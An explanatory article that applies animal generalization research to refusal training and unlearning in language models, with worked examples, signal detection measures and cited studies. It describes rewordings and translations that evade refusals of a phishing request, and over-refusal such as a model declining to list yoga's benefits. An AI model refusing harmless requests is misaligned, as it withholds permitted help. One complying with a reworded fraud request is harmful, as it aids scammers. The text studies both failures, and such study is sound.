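# How far suppression of a behavior in language models spreads to related inputs

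## Refusal training, unlearning and the generalization gradient

Training on enormous amounts of text leaves large language models able to do things their developers do not want, such as writing fraudulent messages or repeating private facts about real people. Developers respond with suppression, which is further training to stop a model from showing a behavior it could otherwise show. The two main forms are refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from it. Both use a limited set of examples, but users can type anything, so how well they work depends largely on how far the effect spreads from those examples to similar inputs. Psychologists have studied this kind of spread, called generalization, in animals and people since the early twentieth century.

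Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse one request: "Write an email that tricks bank customers into giving up their passwords." Four other inputs are related to this request.

- A rewording: "Draft a notice in a bank's name so that account holders reply with their login details."
- A translation of the original request into Turkish.
- The same aim inside a different task. The model is working as an agent with access to a mailbox, and the user tells it to write to everyone on a customer list as the bank's security team and save the passwords that come back.
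- A harmless request that shares the original's words: "Write an email that warns bank customers about tricks for getting their passwords."

The developer wants the model to refuse the rewording, the translation and the mailbox job, but to answer the request for a warning helpfully. The training example does not determine whether it will, because a single request paired with a refusal fits many rules, such as "refuse this exact sentence", "refuse English sentences about passwords" and "refuse anything that helps with fraud". Only tests on new inputs can show which rule the trained model comes closest to following.

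### How developers train a model to refuse

Refusal training further trains a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or with rewards for refusing. In the simplest version, the developer collects harmful requests, writes a refusal y for each request x, and makes the refusal more probable by training the model to lower −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x. The same procedure teaches a model any other kind of answer.

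Preference training uses two answers to each request, a refusal y⁺ and a compliant answer y⁻, and teaches the model to favor the refusal. A common method, direct preference optimization, minimizes

−log σ( β [ log p(y⁺ | x)/p₀(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)/p₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

Here p₀ is the model before this training, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to p₀. The loss falls when the refusal's probability has increased more, relative to p₀, than the compliant answer's.

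In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning from prepared ones. A grader, usually another model, scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. For harmful requests, the grader scores refusals higher. The model therefore gets feedback on its own answers, which are more varied than a fixed list of refusals. But the requests still come from a finite collection, so the problem of the four relatives remains under all three methods.

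Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open chat models, some trained to refuse by fine-tuning on example answers and others by preference training. In every model they found a refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity that tracks whether the model refuses. They computed it by subtracting the model's average activity on harmless instructions from its average activity on harmful ones. Erasing the pattern largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

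The yoga answer is an extreme case of over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. The experimenters produced it artificially, but it suggests that refusal in ordinary use is also a single response that many different inputs can trigger, rather than a separate habit for each forbidden topic. If so, we can ask how strongly a given input triggers it.

### How unlearning works

The cleanest way to remove knowledge from a model is to train it again from scratch without the offending data. For a modern language model that costs too much, so researchers look for something cheaper. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model without retraining it from scratch. It needs two collections of examples. The forget set holds what the model should lose, and the retain set holds examples on which its performance should stay the same. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026),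 in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, write the objective in a form that covers most methods. For a single language it reduces to

J(θ) = J_forget(θ) + λ · J_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The forget term is an average over the forget set and gets smaller as the model stops giving the targeted answers. The retain term is an average over the retain set and gets smaller as the model answers those questions correctly. The weight λ is a positive number that sets the price of damage to retained knowledge: a large λ protects the retain set at the risk of incomplete forgetting, and a small one does the opposite.

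Methods differ mainly in the forget term. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, making the correct answer to each forget question less probable. Negative preference optimization also lowers that probability, but its updates shrink as the probability falls further below its value before unlearning. Training toward "I don't know" teaches the model to admit ignorance instead of giving the correct answer.

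Negative preference optimization pushes more gently than gradient ascent to address a defect in that method. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so gradient ascent can always improve its score by making an improbable answer even less probable, and each such step changes parameters that the model also uses for other things. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced the gentler method, calls the end point "catastrophic collapse" in its subtitle. Its experiments compare the method with gradient ascent alone, gradient ascent with a retain term, and gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model's output. The retain term and the penalty are meant to restrain gradient ascent, since the forget term has no built-in limit.

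Unlearning is very close to refusal training when the model is trained to reply "I don't know." Xiang and colleagues mainly use direct preference optimization, with an "I don't know" reply as the preferred answer and the true answer as the rejected one. Apart from the retain term, this is the loss given above for refusals, with a fact in place of a harmful request. It is therefore reasonable to ask the same questions about how far each spreads, although a model trained this way may have lost only its readiness to answer.

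Much of the research on unlearning uses the benchmark from Maini and colleagues' *TOFU* (2024), short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions with answers about each, 4,000 pairs in all. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) gives a sample question about the themes that one of them, Hina Ameen, explores in the invented book "Shale Stories". An experimenter first trains a model on all 200 authors and then applies an unlearning method to a few. The standard versions remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, which is 2, 10 or 20 people.

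Inventing the authors gives the experimenter control over where the model's knowledge of them came from. No model can have learned about Hina Ameen from a newspaper, whereas facts about a real novelist appear in thousands of documents that nobody could list completely. It also lets the experimenter compare the unlearned model with the ideal result, a second model trained only on the retained authors. The benchmark measures forget quality as the p-value from a statistical test of whether the two models differ. Unusually, a high value is the goal, because it means the test did not detect a difference. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, most of the older methods that *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* tested did not get above 0.05. A high value still deserves some caution, especially in the smallest version of the task, because a test on 40 questions can miss a difference that 400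 would expose.

TOFU also tests whether the model has lost other knowledge. Besides the forget set, it includes questions about the retained invented authors, real authors, and general world facts. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists 400 questions for the retained authors, 100 for the real ones and 117 for world facts. These sets are roughly in order of increasing distance from the forgotten material, since the retained authors are also invented, the real authors share only their profession, and the world facts have nothing to do with writers. The original sets don't test the forgotten facts under a new wording or in a new language. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) later did so, using adversarial and multilingual questions on models that had unlearned two authors.

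### The pigeons of Guttman and Kalish

Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish (1956) established the method for measuring this kind of spread in an experiment with pigeons. They placed hungry birds in a box with a small disk on the wall, lit from behind with light of a single wavelength. For one group it was 550 nanometers, a yellowish green. Pecking the disk brought food only occasionally, at unpredictable times. Birds trained this way keep pecking long after the food stops, which the experimenters needed for the test, when they gave no food. They repeatedly changed the disk's color, using a range of wavelengths on both sides of the trained one in mixed order, and counted the pecks at each.

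The test had to be run without food. If the pigeons had kept earning food, they would have been trained on every new color, and the later counts would have reflected that training.

Guttman and Kalish then plotted the number of pecks against wavelength. The curve peaked at or very near the color the bird had trained on and fell smoothly on either side, so a slightly different green still drew many pecks and a distant color drew few. Groups of birds trained on other wavelengths produced similar curves around their own colors. A curve of response strength against distance from the training example is called a generalization gradient. The textbook chapter *Attention & Categorization* gives three usual features: a peak at the trained stimulus, a smooth decline and symmetry between the two sides. The width of the gradient indicates how far the learning has spread. The more stimuli an animal treats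 alike, the wider and shallower its gradient.

Accounts of the exact shape differ slightly. The two experimenters described their work for general readers in Scientific American's *Experiments in Discrimination*, whose summary describes the pecking rate as declining "in proportion to the difference in wavelength". Taken literally, that means the rate falls in a straight line on each side of the peak. In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed evidence from psychology and animal behavior research. They concluded that a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve fits such data better than the exponential decline that others had often proposed, most famously Roger Shepard in a general law of generalization. The smooth decline matters more here than the formula.

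Ghirlanda and Enquist found similar smooth declines in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, with light and with sound, and for inborn as well as learned reactions. Stimuli that differ in intensity, such as loud and soft tones, are an important exception. The response often keeps rising past the familiar stimulus instead of peaking there, so the animal responds more strongly to some new stimuli than to any it has met before. Harmfulness could well work like intensity for a language model. A model that has learned to refuse moderately harmful requests might refuse much worse ones even more reliably, and a gradient measured along harmfulness would then look quite unlike the pigeons' curve.

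Training on one stimulus does not always produce a generalization gradient. Jenkins and Harrison gave pigeons food for pecking while a 1,000-hertz tone sounded, then tested them with tones from 300 to 3,500 hertz. *Attention & Categorization* reports that birds with no chance to learn that pecking could go unrewarded pecked equally during all the tones. *Searching for nothing* describes birds that had also spent time without the tone and without food, and these pecked less the further a tone was from 1,000 hertz. They had received a form of discrimination training, in which some stimuli bring the reward and others do not. By analogy, if refusal training contained only harmful requests and refusals, nothing in it would lead the model to answer any request.

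More practice with a single example can also make a response more specific to it. Hearst and Koresko trained four groups of pigeons to peck at a disk with a vertical line on it, for between 2 and 14 sessions of 50 minutes, and then tilted the line. Birds trained for 2 sessions pecked about 50% more at the vertical line than at a horizontal one, while birds trained for 14 sessions pecked more than three times as much at the vertical line.

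The experiment can be adapted closely to language models. The request from the training set replaces the trained wavelength, related requests replace the other colors, and the refusal rate replaces the number of pecks. Testing is easier with a model, because an experimenter can hold its parameters fixed and start a new conversation for every input, so that no test question affects the next. A pigeon may learn during an unrewarded test that the new colors never bring food, which some psychologists avoid by showing each bird only one new stimulus. The horizontal axis is harder to define because, unlike wavelength, the difference between an English request and its Turkish translation has no unit of measurement.

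Psychologists also measure gradients of inhibition, which they get when a response has failed to bring an expected reward in the presence of some stimulus. These gradients have a valley where the other curves have a peak. If the vertical axis shows correct answers, successful unlearning should produce a similar valley, with its lowest point at the forget set. Xiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the invented authors in English and had a second model judge whether its answers matched the true ones in meaning. Unlearning in English lowered the score on the forget set by 90 points, from 93. This result does not show how wide the valley is or whether it includes other authors, which has to be measured separately.

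### Spreading too little and spreading too far

People who train detector dogs face the same problem as developers. A dog trained to signal cocaine using pure samples must also signal cocaine that contains other impurities or was made by a different process. It must also ignore snapdragons, which give off methyl benzoate, the main odor compound of cocaine. Moser, Bizo and Brown (2019), in *Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs*, point out that dogs miss targets when they generalize too little and raise false alarms when they generalize too much.

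Suppression can go wrong in the same two ways. It spreads too little when an input the developer meant to cover still gets the old behavior, as when the model refuses a request for a fraudulent email in English but fulfills it in Turkish. It spreads too far when it affects inputs the developer meant to leave alone, which is called over-refusal after refusal training and collateral forgetting (the loss of knowledge outside the forget set) after unlearning.

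A single gradient can produce both faults in the same model, even though they seem like opposites. Suppose a model's probability of refusing follows a bell curve, exp(−d²/2s²), where d is the difference in wording from the trained request and s is the width of the curve. The harmless request for a warning reuses most of the original's words, so it is closest, at a distance of 0.5. The rewording is at 1, the mailbox job at 2, and the Turkish translation, which shares hardly any words with the original, at 3. These distances are made up, but the refusal rates are calculated from them using the formula.

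| Input | Distance | Right response | Narrow curve (s = 0.75) | Medium curve (s = 1.5) | Wide curve (s = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless warning | 0.5 | Answer | 80% refused | 95% refused | 99% refused |
| Rewording | 1 | Refuse | 41% refused | 80% refused | 95% refused |
| Mailbox job | 2 | Refuse | 3% refused | 41% refused | 80% refused |
| Turkish translation | 3 | Refuse | Under 1% refused | 14% refused | 61% refused |

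With the medium curve, the model refuses 95% of the time when a user wants to warn bank customers, and complies with the fraudulent request 86% of the time when it is in Turkish. A wider curve makes the model refuse more of the fraud, but also refuse the harmless request slightly more often. With a narrower curve, it refuses the harmless request somewhat less often but complies with nearly all the distant fraud. No width produces the right response to all four inputs, because the harmless one is closer to the trained request on this scale than any of the harmful ones are.

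Trainers can partly control the width of the gradient. According to Moser and colleagues, practice with varied examples of a target broadens a dog's gradient, and more practice with few examples narrows it. In one experiment, two dogs trained on ten herb mixtures containing chamomile recognized it in new mixtures better than three dogs trained on chamomile alone. Five dogs are very few, but a larger study also suggests that training on a single pure substance has this weakness. In that study, 15 dogs trained only on pure ammonium nitrate, an ingredient of homemade explosives, were right 66.7% of the time with the fertilizer-grade version. Adding rewordings and translations to a model's refusal examples is like training dogs on the herb mixtures. If the model responds to wording, however, the extra examples will also make it refuse more harmless requests that sound similar.

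Whether a model responds to wording is an empirical question, and psychologists have debated a similar question about animals. *Attention & Categorization* describes one view, that an animal responds to a new stimulus according to how many features it shares with the old one. A pigeon that has learned to peck at the letter R should peck a fair amount at P, which has the same upright line and half-oval, and less or not at all at V. On another view, the animal responds most to whatever it takes to be a good example of a category. The two views make different predictions for the request about bank customers. If a model's refusals depend on shared words, it should refuse the harmless warning more often than the Turkish request for a fraudulent email. If they depend on a category such as "helps with fraud", it should refuse the Turkish request more often.

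## Measuring the distance between two inputs

The shape of a generalization gradient depends on how the experimenter measures distance. The made-up refusal rates for the bank request followed a bell curve, exp(−d²/2s²). If the experimenter had recorded the square of each distance, D = d², the same refusals would have followed exp(−D/2s²), an exponential decay with a sharp peak and a long tail. A scale that reorders the inputs changes the shape even more. The harmless warning was the closest input by wording, and the Turkish translation was the most distant. Ranking the inputs by what the user wants done swaps these two. The medium curve's refusal rates then run 14%, 80%, 41%, 95%, and the model no longer seems to have a gradient.

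Distance is how much a test input differs from the training example on a stated scale. The experimenter fixes the scale before seeing the responses, so that the distances in a gradient don't depend on the result.

Guttman and Kalish measured distance in wavelength, but even a physical unit can be a misleading measure of similarity. Shepard (1994), in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, points out that people generalize more between red and violet, which are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, than from either one to green. A generalization gradient that started at red would therefore fall and then rise again when plotted against wavelength.

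An experimenter's own judgment of similarity can also mislead. Blough notes in *The Perception of Similarity* that white flowers that look alike to people can look quite different to bees, because the flowers reflect ultraviolet light differently. Experience also affects perceived similarity. For example, Japanese speakers hear "L" and "R" as very similar, while English speakers hear them as distinct sounds. Two prompts that a developer considers nearly identical could likewise be far apart for a language model.

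### Shepard's law of generalization

Roger Shepard derived the distance between stimuli from the subject's own behavior. In 1987 he proposed that every set of stimuli has a psychological space, a map on which the chance of carrying a response over from one stimulus to another depends only on the distance between them. He drew such maps with multidimensional scaling, a procedure that takes data on how similar each pair of stimuli is and looks for the arrangement of points, in as few dimensions as possible, that best reproduces those similarities. *On the Dynamics of Generalization* (Staddon and Reid, 1990) gives an example with three stimuli. If A differs from B by 1, B from C by 1, and A from C by 2, the stimuli fit on a straight line. If all three differences are 1, they form a triangle, which requires two dimensions.

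Shepard applied the procedure to Guttman and Kalish's pigeon data and to people's judgments of 14 colors. The map of the human judgments was a circle, with red next to violet. In both cases, the response fell with distance on the map, closely following an exponential curve with one fitted parameter.

To explain this, Shepard supposed that things with the same consequence occupy a connected region of the psychological space. An animal that has eaten one berry and fallen ill can easily see that the next berry is a little different, but it has to decide whether the difference matters. It knows that the region of things that cause illness includes the berry it ate, but not how large the region is or where its edges are, so it can only estimate the probability that the region also includes the new berry.

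In one dimension we can work this out exactly. Put the familiar stimulus at 0 and the new one at a distance x to its right. The region is an interval of unknown length s that covers 0. An interval of length s can cover 0 by starting anywhere between −s and 0, and the animal has no reason to prefer one starting point to another. The interval also covers x only if it starts at x − s or later, which leaves a stretch of s − x out of the possible s. The chance that it covers x is therefore (s − x)/s when s is greater than x, and zero otherwise. Averaging over all lengths, each weighted by its probability p(s), gives the generalization gradient:

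g(x) = ∫ₓ^∞ p(s) · (s − x)/s ds

The result is an exact exponential if p(s) = m² s e^(−ms), where m is a positive constant and the average length is 2/m. One way to arrive at this p(s) is to start from m e^(−ms), the distribution that assumes least about a positive length when only its average is known. Multiplying by s allows for the fact that a long interval is more likely than a short one to cover any given point, and the extra factor of m makes the probabilities add up to 1. When we put p(s) into the integral, the s in the denominator cancels:

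g(x) = m² ∫ₓ^∞ (s − x) e^(−ms) ds

Substituting u = s − x turns this into

g(x) = m² e^(−mx) ∫₀^∞ u e^(−mu) du = m² e^(−mx) · (1/m²) = e^(−mx)

If regions are 2 units long on average, m is 1, and the probability of responding is 37% at a distance of 1, 14% at 2 and 5% at 3.

According to Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, any reasonable choice of p(s) gives an approximately exponential gradient. Part of the reason is that differentiating the integral twice gives g″(x) = p(x)/x, which is never negative. So whatever the animal believes about the sizes of regions, the curve is steepest at the trained stimulus and flattens with distance, and it cannot have the rounded top of a bell curve.

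Whether suppression falls off with distance as an exponential or as a bell curve would matter to a developer. Suppose both curves start at 100% and reach 50% at a distance of 1. At a distance of 0.25, the exponential is at 84% and the bell curve at 96%. At a distance of 3, the exponential is at 12.5% and the bell curve at 0.2%. If refusals followed the exponential, trivial rewordings would get some harmful requests through, but a little of the suppression would reach very distant inputs. If they followed the bell curve, small rewordings would get few requests through, but distant inputs would get almost no protection.

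The derivation covers learning from a single example, but refusal training uses many. Shepard and Kannappan simulated both cases in a small neural network with 20 input units, each standing for one value on a scale such as pitch. After training on one stimulus, the network's response fell off exponentially on either side of it. When they rewarded responses only to a compact block of stimuli, the response approached 1 throughout the block and dropped sharply to near 0 outside it. A model trained on thousands of varied harmful requests might therefore refuse evenly across a wide region and stop abruptly at its edge, and this would not be evidence against Shepard's theory.

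### The test on natural images

Most of the early evidence for the law came from simple stimuli such as colors, circles and speech sounds, in sets of perhaps 10 or 20. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023), Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues tested it on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each. They used an existing collection of 214,200 ratings of how similar two pictures were. They also collected 390,819 judgments from 2,406 people in the United States, who answered questions such as how likely the animal in one picture is to have a certain enzyme if the animal in another has it. The enzyme was fictitious, so nobody could answer from knowledge of biology.

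They then used multidimensional scaling to place the pictures in a four-dimensional space, separately for each category and kind of judgment. They fitted several curves to the relation between distance and judgment. The table shows the share of the variation in the judgments that each curve explains.

| Judgment | Pictures | Exponential | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Animals | 85.4% | 78.4% | 85.4% |
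| Similarity | Fruits | 57.5% | 44.1% | 56.3% |
| Similarity | Vegetables | 64.5% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Shared enzyme | Animals | 52.2% | 50.0% | 52.1% |
| Shared enzyme | Fruits | 32.0% | 30.1% | 31.6% |
| Shared enzyme | Vegetables | 20.2% | 18.4% | 19.2% |

The exponential fits better than the straight line in every case, but by only about two percentage points on the enzyme questions, which test generalization. The quadratic fits almost as well as the exponential. All six quadratic curves flatten with distance, as the theory requires, so the results support the general form of the law more strongly than its exact formula.

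Marjieh and colleagues fit a very flexible curve, though not a bell curve specifically. The flexible curve could have taken on a rounded top if the data had one, but it improved on the exponential by less than one percentage point in every case. This is some evidence against a bell shape, but few pairs of pictures were very similar, so the region where a rounded top would appear contributed little to the fit.

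### Bell curves and other exceptions

Bell-shaped gradients are nonetheless common. Ghirlanda and Enquist favored them in their review, and Staddon and Reid report that experimenters find them at least as often as exponential ones. In *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, Chater and Vitányi (2003) describe many such results from identification experiments, in which people learn a separate response for each stimulus and the experimenter counts how often they confuse one stimulus with another.

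One explanation they consider plausible is that bell curves appear when people have trouble telling the stimuli apart, while Shepard's law applies when people can see the difference and must decide whether it matters. A language model receives the exact text of a prompt, so it should have less trouble telling two prompts apart than a person has with two shades of green. If this explanation is right, the model's generalization gradients should look more like exponentials. This is only a guess, because the model's later processing could still blur two similar phrases together.

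Staddon and Reid show that a single process can produce both shapes. In their model, a stimulus activates one unit in a row, and at every step each unit's activity moves toward the average of its two neighbors'. While the stimulus is present, the activity forms a sharp peak that is close to exponential. After the stimulus ends, the peak becomes a bell curve that widens over time. If the ends of the row are held fixed and the stimulus stays on long enough, the curve approaches a triangle. Inferring the mechanism behind a gradient from its shape would therefore be rash. The shapes are also hard to tell apart. Chater and Vitányi warn that comparisons between curves often remain inconclusive even with very large datasets, and an experiment on refusals may have only four or five distances to work with.

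Another problem is that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, but people don't always confuse two things equally often in both directions. They tend to remember a complex thing as a simpler one, such as mauve as bright red, more often than the reverse. If suppression spread more readily from English to Turkish than from Turkish to English, an ordinary measure of distance couldn't represent the difference.

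### Four scales for prompts

Chater and Vitányi also doubt that a point in space can represent a line of Shakespeare or the plot of *Hamlet*, because so much depends on how the parts are related. The meaning of a prompt depends on such relations too. "The bank warns the customer about the thief" and "The thief warns the customer about the bank" contain the same words but mean different things. Researchers still need some way to measure the distance between prompts, and they have four main options.

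In graded rewriting, the experimenter writes a series of versions that differ more and more from the original. The first might replace one word, a later one might change the sentence structure, and the last might pursue the same aim in a different setting. In a more systematic series, each step removes one more attribute that the test input shares with the training example. The experimenter knows exactly what has changed, but the steps can't be measured in a common unit, so the results can show whether refusals decline along the series but not whether they decline exponentially.

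Text-embedding similarity gives a number for any two texts. An embedding model, usually separate from the model under test, turns each text into a long list of numbers, a vector. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. One minus the cosine can serve as the distance. This is cheap and repeatable, but it measures what the embedding model's developers trained it to treat as similar, and the model under test may treat different things as similar.

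Hidden-state similarity avoids that problem. Hidden states are the internal activity of the model under test as it processes a text, and they can be compared with the same cosine. Researchers also use hidden-state similarity to predict which other facts a model will lose in unlearning. But the experimenter has to choose a layer and a position in the text, and different choices can give different distances. Training also alters the hidden states, so an experimenter should take them from the model before suppression. A similar effect appeared in Shepard and Kannappan's network when they let its internal connections change. They trained it to give ten different responses, one after another, to the same five neighboring stimuli, and then trained a new response to just one of the five. The new response dropped off more sharply at the edges of that group, because the earlier training had stretched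 the space there.

The last scale, language kinship, applies only to translations. English is closely related to German, more distantly related to Hindi, and, as far as linguists can establish, unrelated to Turkish. Linguists worked out these relationships long before language models existed, so nobody can have adjusted them to fit a result. But kinship may have little to do with what affects a model. English shares an alphabet with Turkish but not with Hindi, and the amount of training text differs greatly between languages.

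| Scale | What sets the distance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Graded rewriting | The number or kind of changes the experimenter makes | Steps have no common size |
| Text embedding | The angle between two vectors from an embedding model | May not match what the tested model treats as similar |
| Hidden states | The angle between the tested model's internal states | Depends on layer and position, and changes with training |
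| Kinship of languages | How closely linguists consider two languages related | Ignores alphabet and amount of training text |

The scales can give very different distances between a request and its negation. One example is the pair "Write an email that persuades bank customers to tell callers their passwords" and the same sentence with "not" before "to tell". A well-trained model should refuse the first and help with the second, but they are only one word apart in graded rewriting and at distance zero on the scale of languages, since both are in English.

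The simplest embedding counts how often each word occurs. The request has 12 different words and the negation has the same 12 plus "not", so their cosine is 12/√(12 × 13), or about 0.96. The rewording "Draft a message convincing account holders they should reveal login details over the phone" has no words in common with the request, so their cosine is 0. By this measure, the harmless negation is very close to the harmful request, while the harmful rewording is as far from it as possible.

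Modern embeddings are much better than word counts at recognizing a rewording, because developers train them to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Negation can still be difficult. Both sentences are about bank customers, callers and passwords, so an embedding that mainly reflects topic will put them close together. The two sentences should also have similar hidden states in the model's early layers, which stay close to the words. But if the model refuses one and answers the other, the hidden states must differ by the time it starts to reply, and Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction is one place to look for the difference.

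Chater and Vitányi propose a distance that covers objects of every kind, but it does not solve this problem. They define the distance between two things as the length of the shortest computer program that turns a description of each into one of the other. A photograph and its negative are far apart when compared pixel by pixel, but almost zero distance apart by this measure, because a short program can swap black and white. They prove that a version of Shepard's law holds for this distance under very weak assumptions. But no program can calculate it in general, and it is at least as small, up to a constant, as any computable distance of the same general type. Two prompts are therefore close whenever a simple procedure turns one into the other. Inserting "not" is simple, so the request and its negation would be close by this measure too.

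Each of these scales is a hypothesis about which differences between inputs affect the model, and none is correct for every purpose. If refusals decrease steadily with distance in an embedding but vary erratically with the number of changed words, the embedding better reflects the differences that affect the model.

### The circularity objection

Shepard's method derives distances from responses and then uses those distances to explain the responses, which looks circular and, in the simplest case, is. Suppose a model refuses a rewording 80% of the time, the mailbox job 41% and the Turkish translation 14%. We could define each input's distance as d = −ln r, where r is its refusal rate, which gives distances of 0.22, 0.89 and 1.97. The refusal rate would then equal e^(−d) for every input by definition, even if the model refused at random, so the smooth curve gives us no information about the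 model.

Multidimensional scaling has much less freedom than this because the same map has to account for every pair at once. In the study of natural images, 120 pictures formed 7,140 pairs, so 480 numbers, four for each picture's position in four dimensions, had to reproduce 7,140 judgments. The fit can fail, and for the enzyme questions about vegetables the exponential accounted for only a fifth of the variation. Shepard's form of scaling also uses the order of the similarities instead of their sizes. It assumes that responses decline with distance, but the data determine the shape of the decline, and Shepard reports confirming that the shape did not come from the method.

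The objection fully applies when there is only one trained stimulus. Blough insists that a single gradient does not define how similar the test stimuli are to the trained one. Several overlapping gradients can. The gradients of pigeons trained on different colors have somewhat different shapes when plotted against wavelength. Shepard stretched or compressed the wavelength scale to make five of these gradients as alike as possible. The same adjustment had to work for every group of birds, and there was no guarantee that such an adjustment existed.

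Blough also warns against inferring that two stimuli are similar just because they get equal responses. Pigeons can learn to peck at every photograph in one random set and at none in another, but the photographs in each set presumably don't look alike to them. Likewise, a model may refuse 99% of the time both to write a fraudulent email and to explain how to make a poison, without otherwise treating the two requests as similar.

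The best reply to the objection is to fix the scale using one set of data and then use it to predict another. Blough says of similarity scales in general that a scale found in one task can help predict the results of other tasks with the same stimuli, if the experimenter applies it with care.

Marjieh and colleagues did not test the law this way, because they fitted each curve to the same judgments they had used to draw the map. But they asked both kinds of question about the same pictures, so their data show roughly how well such a prediction would work. Similarity ratings correlated with the enzyme judgments at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. Part of the shortfall is noise, since when they split the enzyme ratings for vegetables randomly in half, the two halves correlated at only 0.19. Even so, the correlation for animals suggests that a good similarity scale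 can predict about half of the variation in how people generalize.

For a language model, the experimenter would first choose a scale and calculate the distance from the training request to every test prompt, using the model from before suppression if the scale depends on hidden states. The experimenter would then train the model to suppress the behavior, measure refusals on some of the prompts to set the width of the curve, and test whether the curve predicts refusals on the rest. The scale has to be chosen beforehand because a model with dozens of layers has dozens of hidden-state scales, and one of them may well give a smooth gradient by chance. A stricter test would keep the same scale and width but repeat the experiment with a different training request and a fresh copy of the original model.

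## Measuring refusal: rates, thresholds and response bias

A generalization gradient for refusal plots the refusal rate against how similar the inputs are to those used in training. This rate depends both on how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones and on how ready it is to refuse any request. Suppose that after further training a model refuses 70% of requests for help with fraud in Turkish, up from 40%. It may have become better at recognizing fraud in Turkish, or it may now refuse more requests of every kind in Turkish, including requests for recipes.

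### Discriminability and criterion

Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. Suppose every request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm, and the model refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold t. For harmless requests, the evidence follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For harmful requests, the distribution has the same spread but a higher mean, and d′ is the difference between the two means. (It has nothing to do with the distance d in the earlier formulas.)

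The model then refuses a harmless request, a false alarm, with probability FA = Φ(−t). It refuses a harmful request, a hit, with probability H = Φ(d′ − t). Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If z is the inverse of Φ, then z(FA) = −t and z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting one from the other gives

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

This is the model's discriminability, or how well its refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Averaging the two and changing the sign gives the criterion,

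c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2 = t − d′/2

which is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two distributions. When c is 0, the model refuses harmless requests as often as it lets harmful ones through. A lower criterion means more refusals of every kind.

A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones has z values of 1.64 and −0.84, so its d′ is about 2.49 and its c is −0.40. A model that refuses 80% and 5% has the same d′ but a c of +0.40. The two models are equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but a developer who tested only harmful requests would prefer the first, and one who tested only harmless requests would prefer the second. A model that refused 95% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones would distinguish them better than either model, with a d′ of 3.29.

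Accuracy doesn't separate discriminability from the criterion either. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the first two models are both right 87.5% of the time. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give a real example from a test of whether models call a tool (an outside program) when they should. Two models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, with each kind of case weighted equally. One rarely called the tool even when it was needed, and the other called it on most examples, including many that didn't need it.

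Both measures also depend on which requests the test includes. Suppose the model with rates of 95% and 20% got its false alarms on harmless requests that sound dangerous. If the experimenter replaces these with ordinary questions about cooking, of which the model refuses 1%, its d′ rises to 3.97 and its c moves from −0.40 to +0.34, although the model is the same. For this reason, Dong and colleagues warn against comparing criteria across benchmarks that only label each example as one where the model should or shouldn't act.

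Lowering the refusal threshold can look like wider generalization. In the made-up example below, the average evidence of harm falls steadily as requests get further from the trained one, from 1.5 above the higher threshold at distance 0 to 1.5 below it at distance 3. The last column shows the same model with its threshold lowered by 1.

| Distance from the trained request | Refused, higher criterion | Refused, lower criterion |
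|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 99% |
| 1 | 69% | 93% |
| 2 | 31% | 69% |
| 3 | 7% | 31% |

Suppression seems to have spread by one unit, but the model is no better at recognizing fraud in an unfamiliar form. To detect this, the experimenter also needs to test harmless requests at every distance, such as Turkish requests for recipes alongside Turkish requests for fraud. If the model refuses both kinds more often and d′ stays the same, only the criterion has changed.

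### What prompts and training change

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a user's conversation. They wrote eight families of prompts, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking about unclear ones. Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level, for a total of 72 prompts. A vague prompt might read "Be safety-first when responding", an explicit one stated when to refuse, and the clearest ones added what to do in doubtful cases.

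Prompt family affected the criterion much more than discriminability (d′). Partial eta squared, the share of the variation a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain, was .286 for the criterion and .080 for d′. Clarity had the same pattern, with .188 for the criterion and .014 for d′, and its effect on d′ was too small to distinguish from chance. Clearer prompts made the models refuse more but did not reliably make them better at choosing what to refuse.

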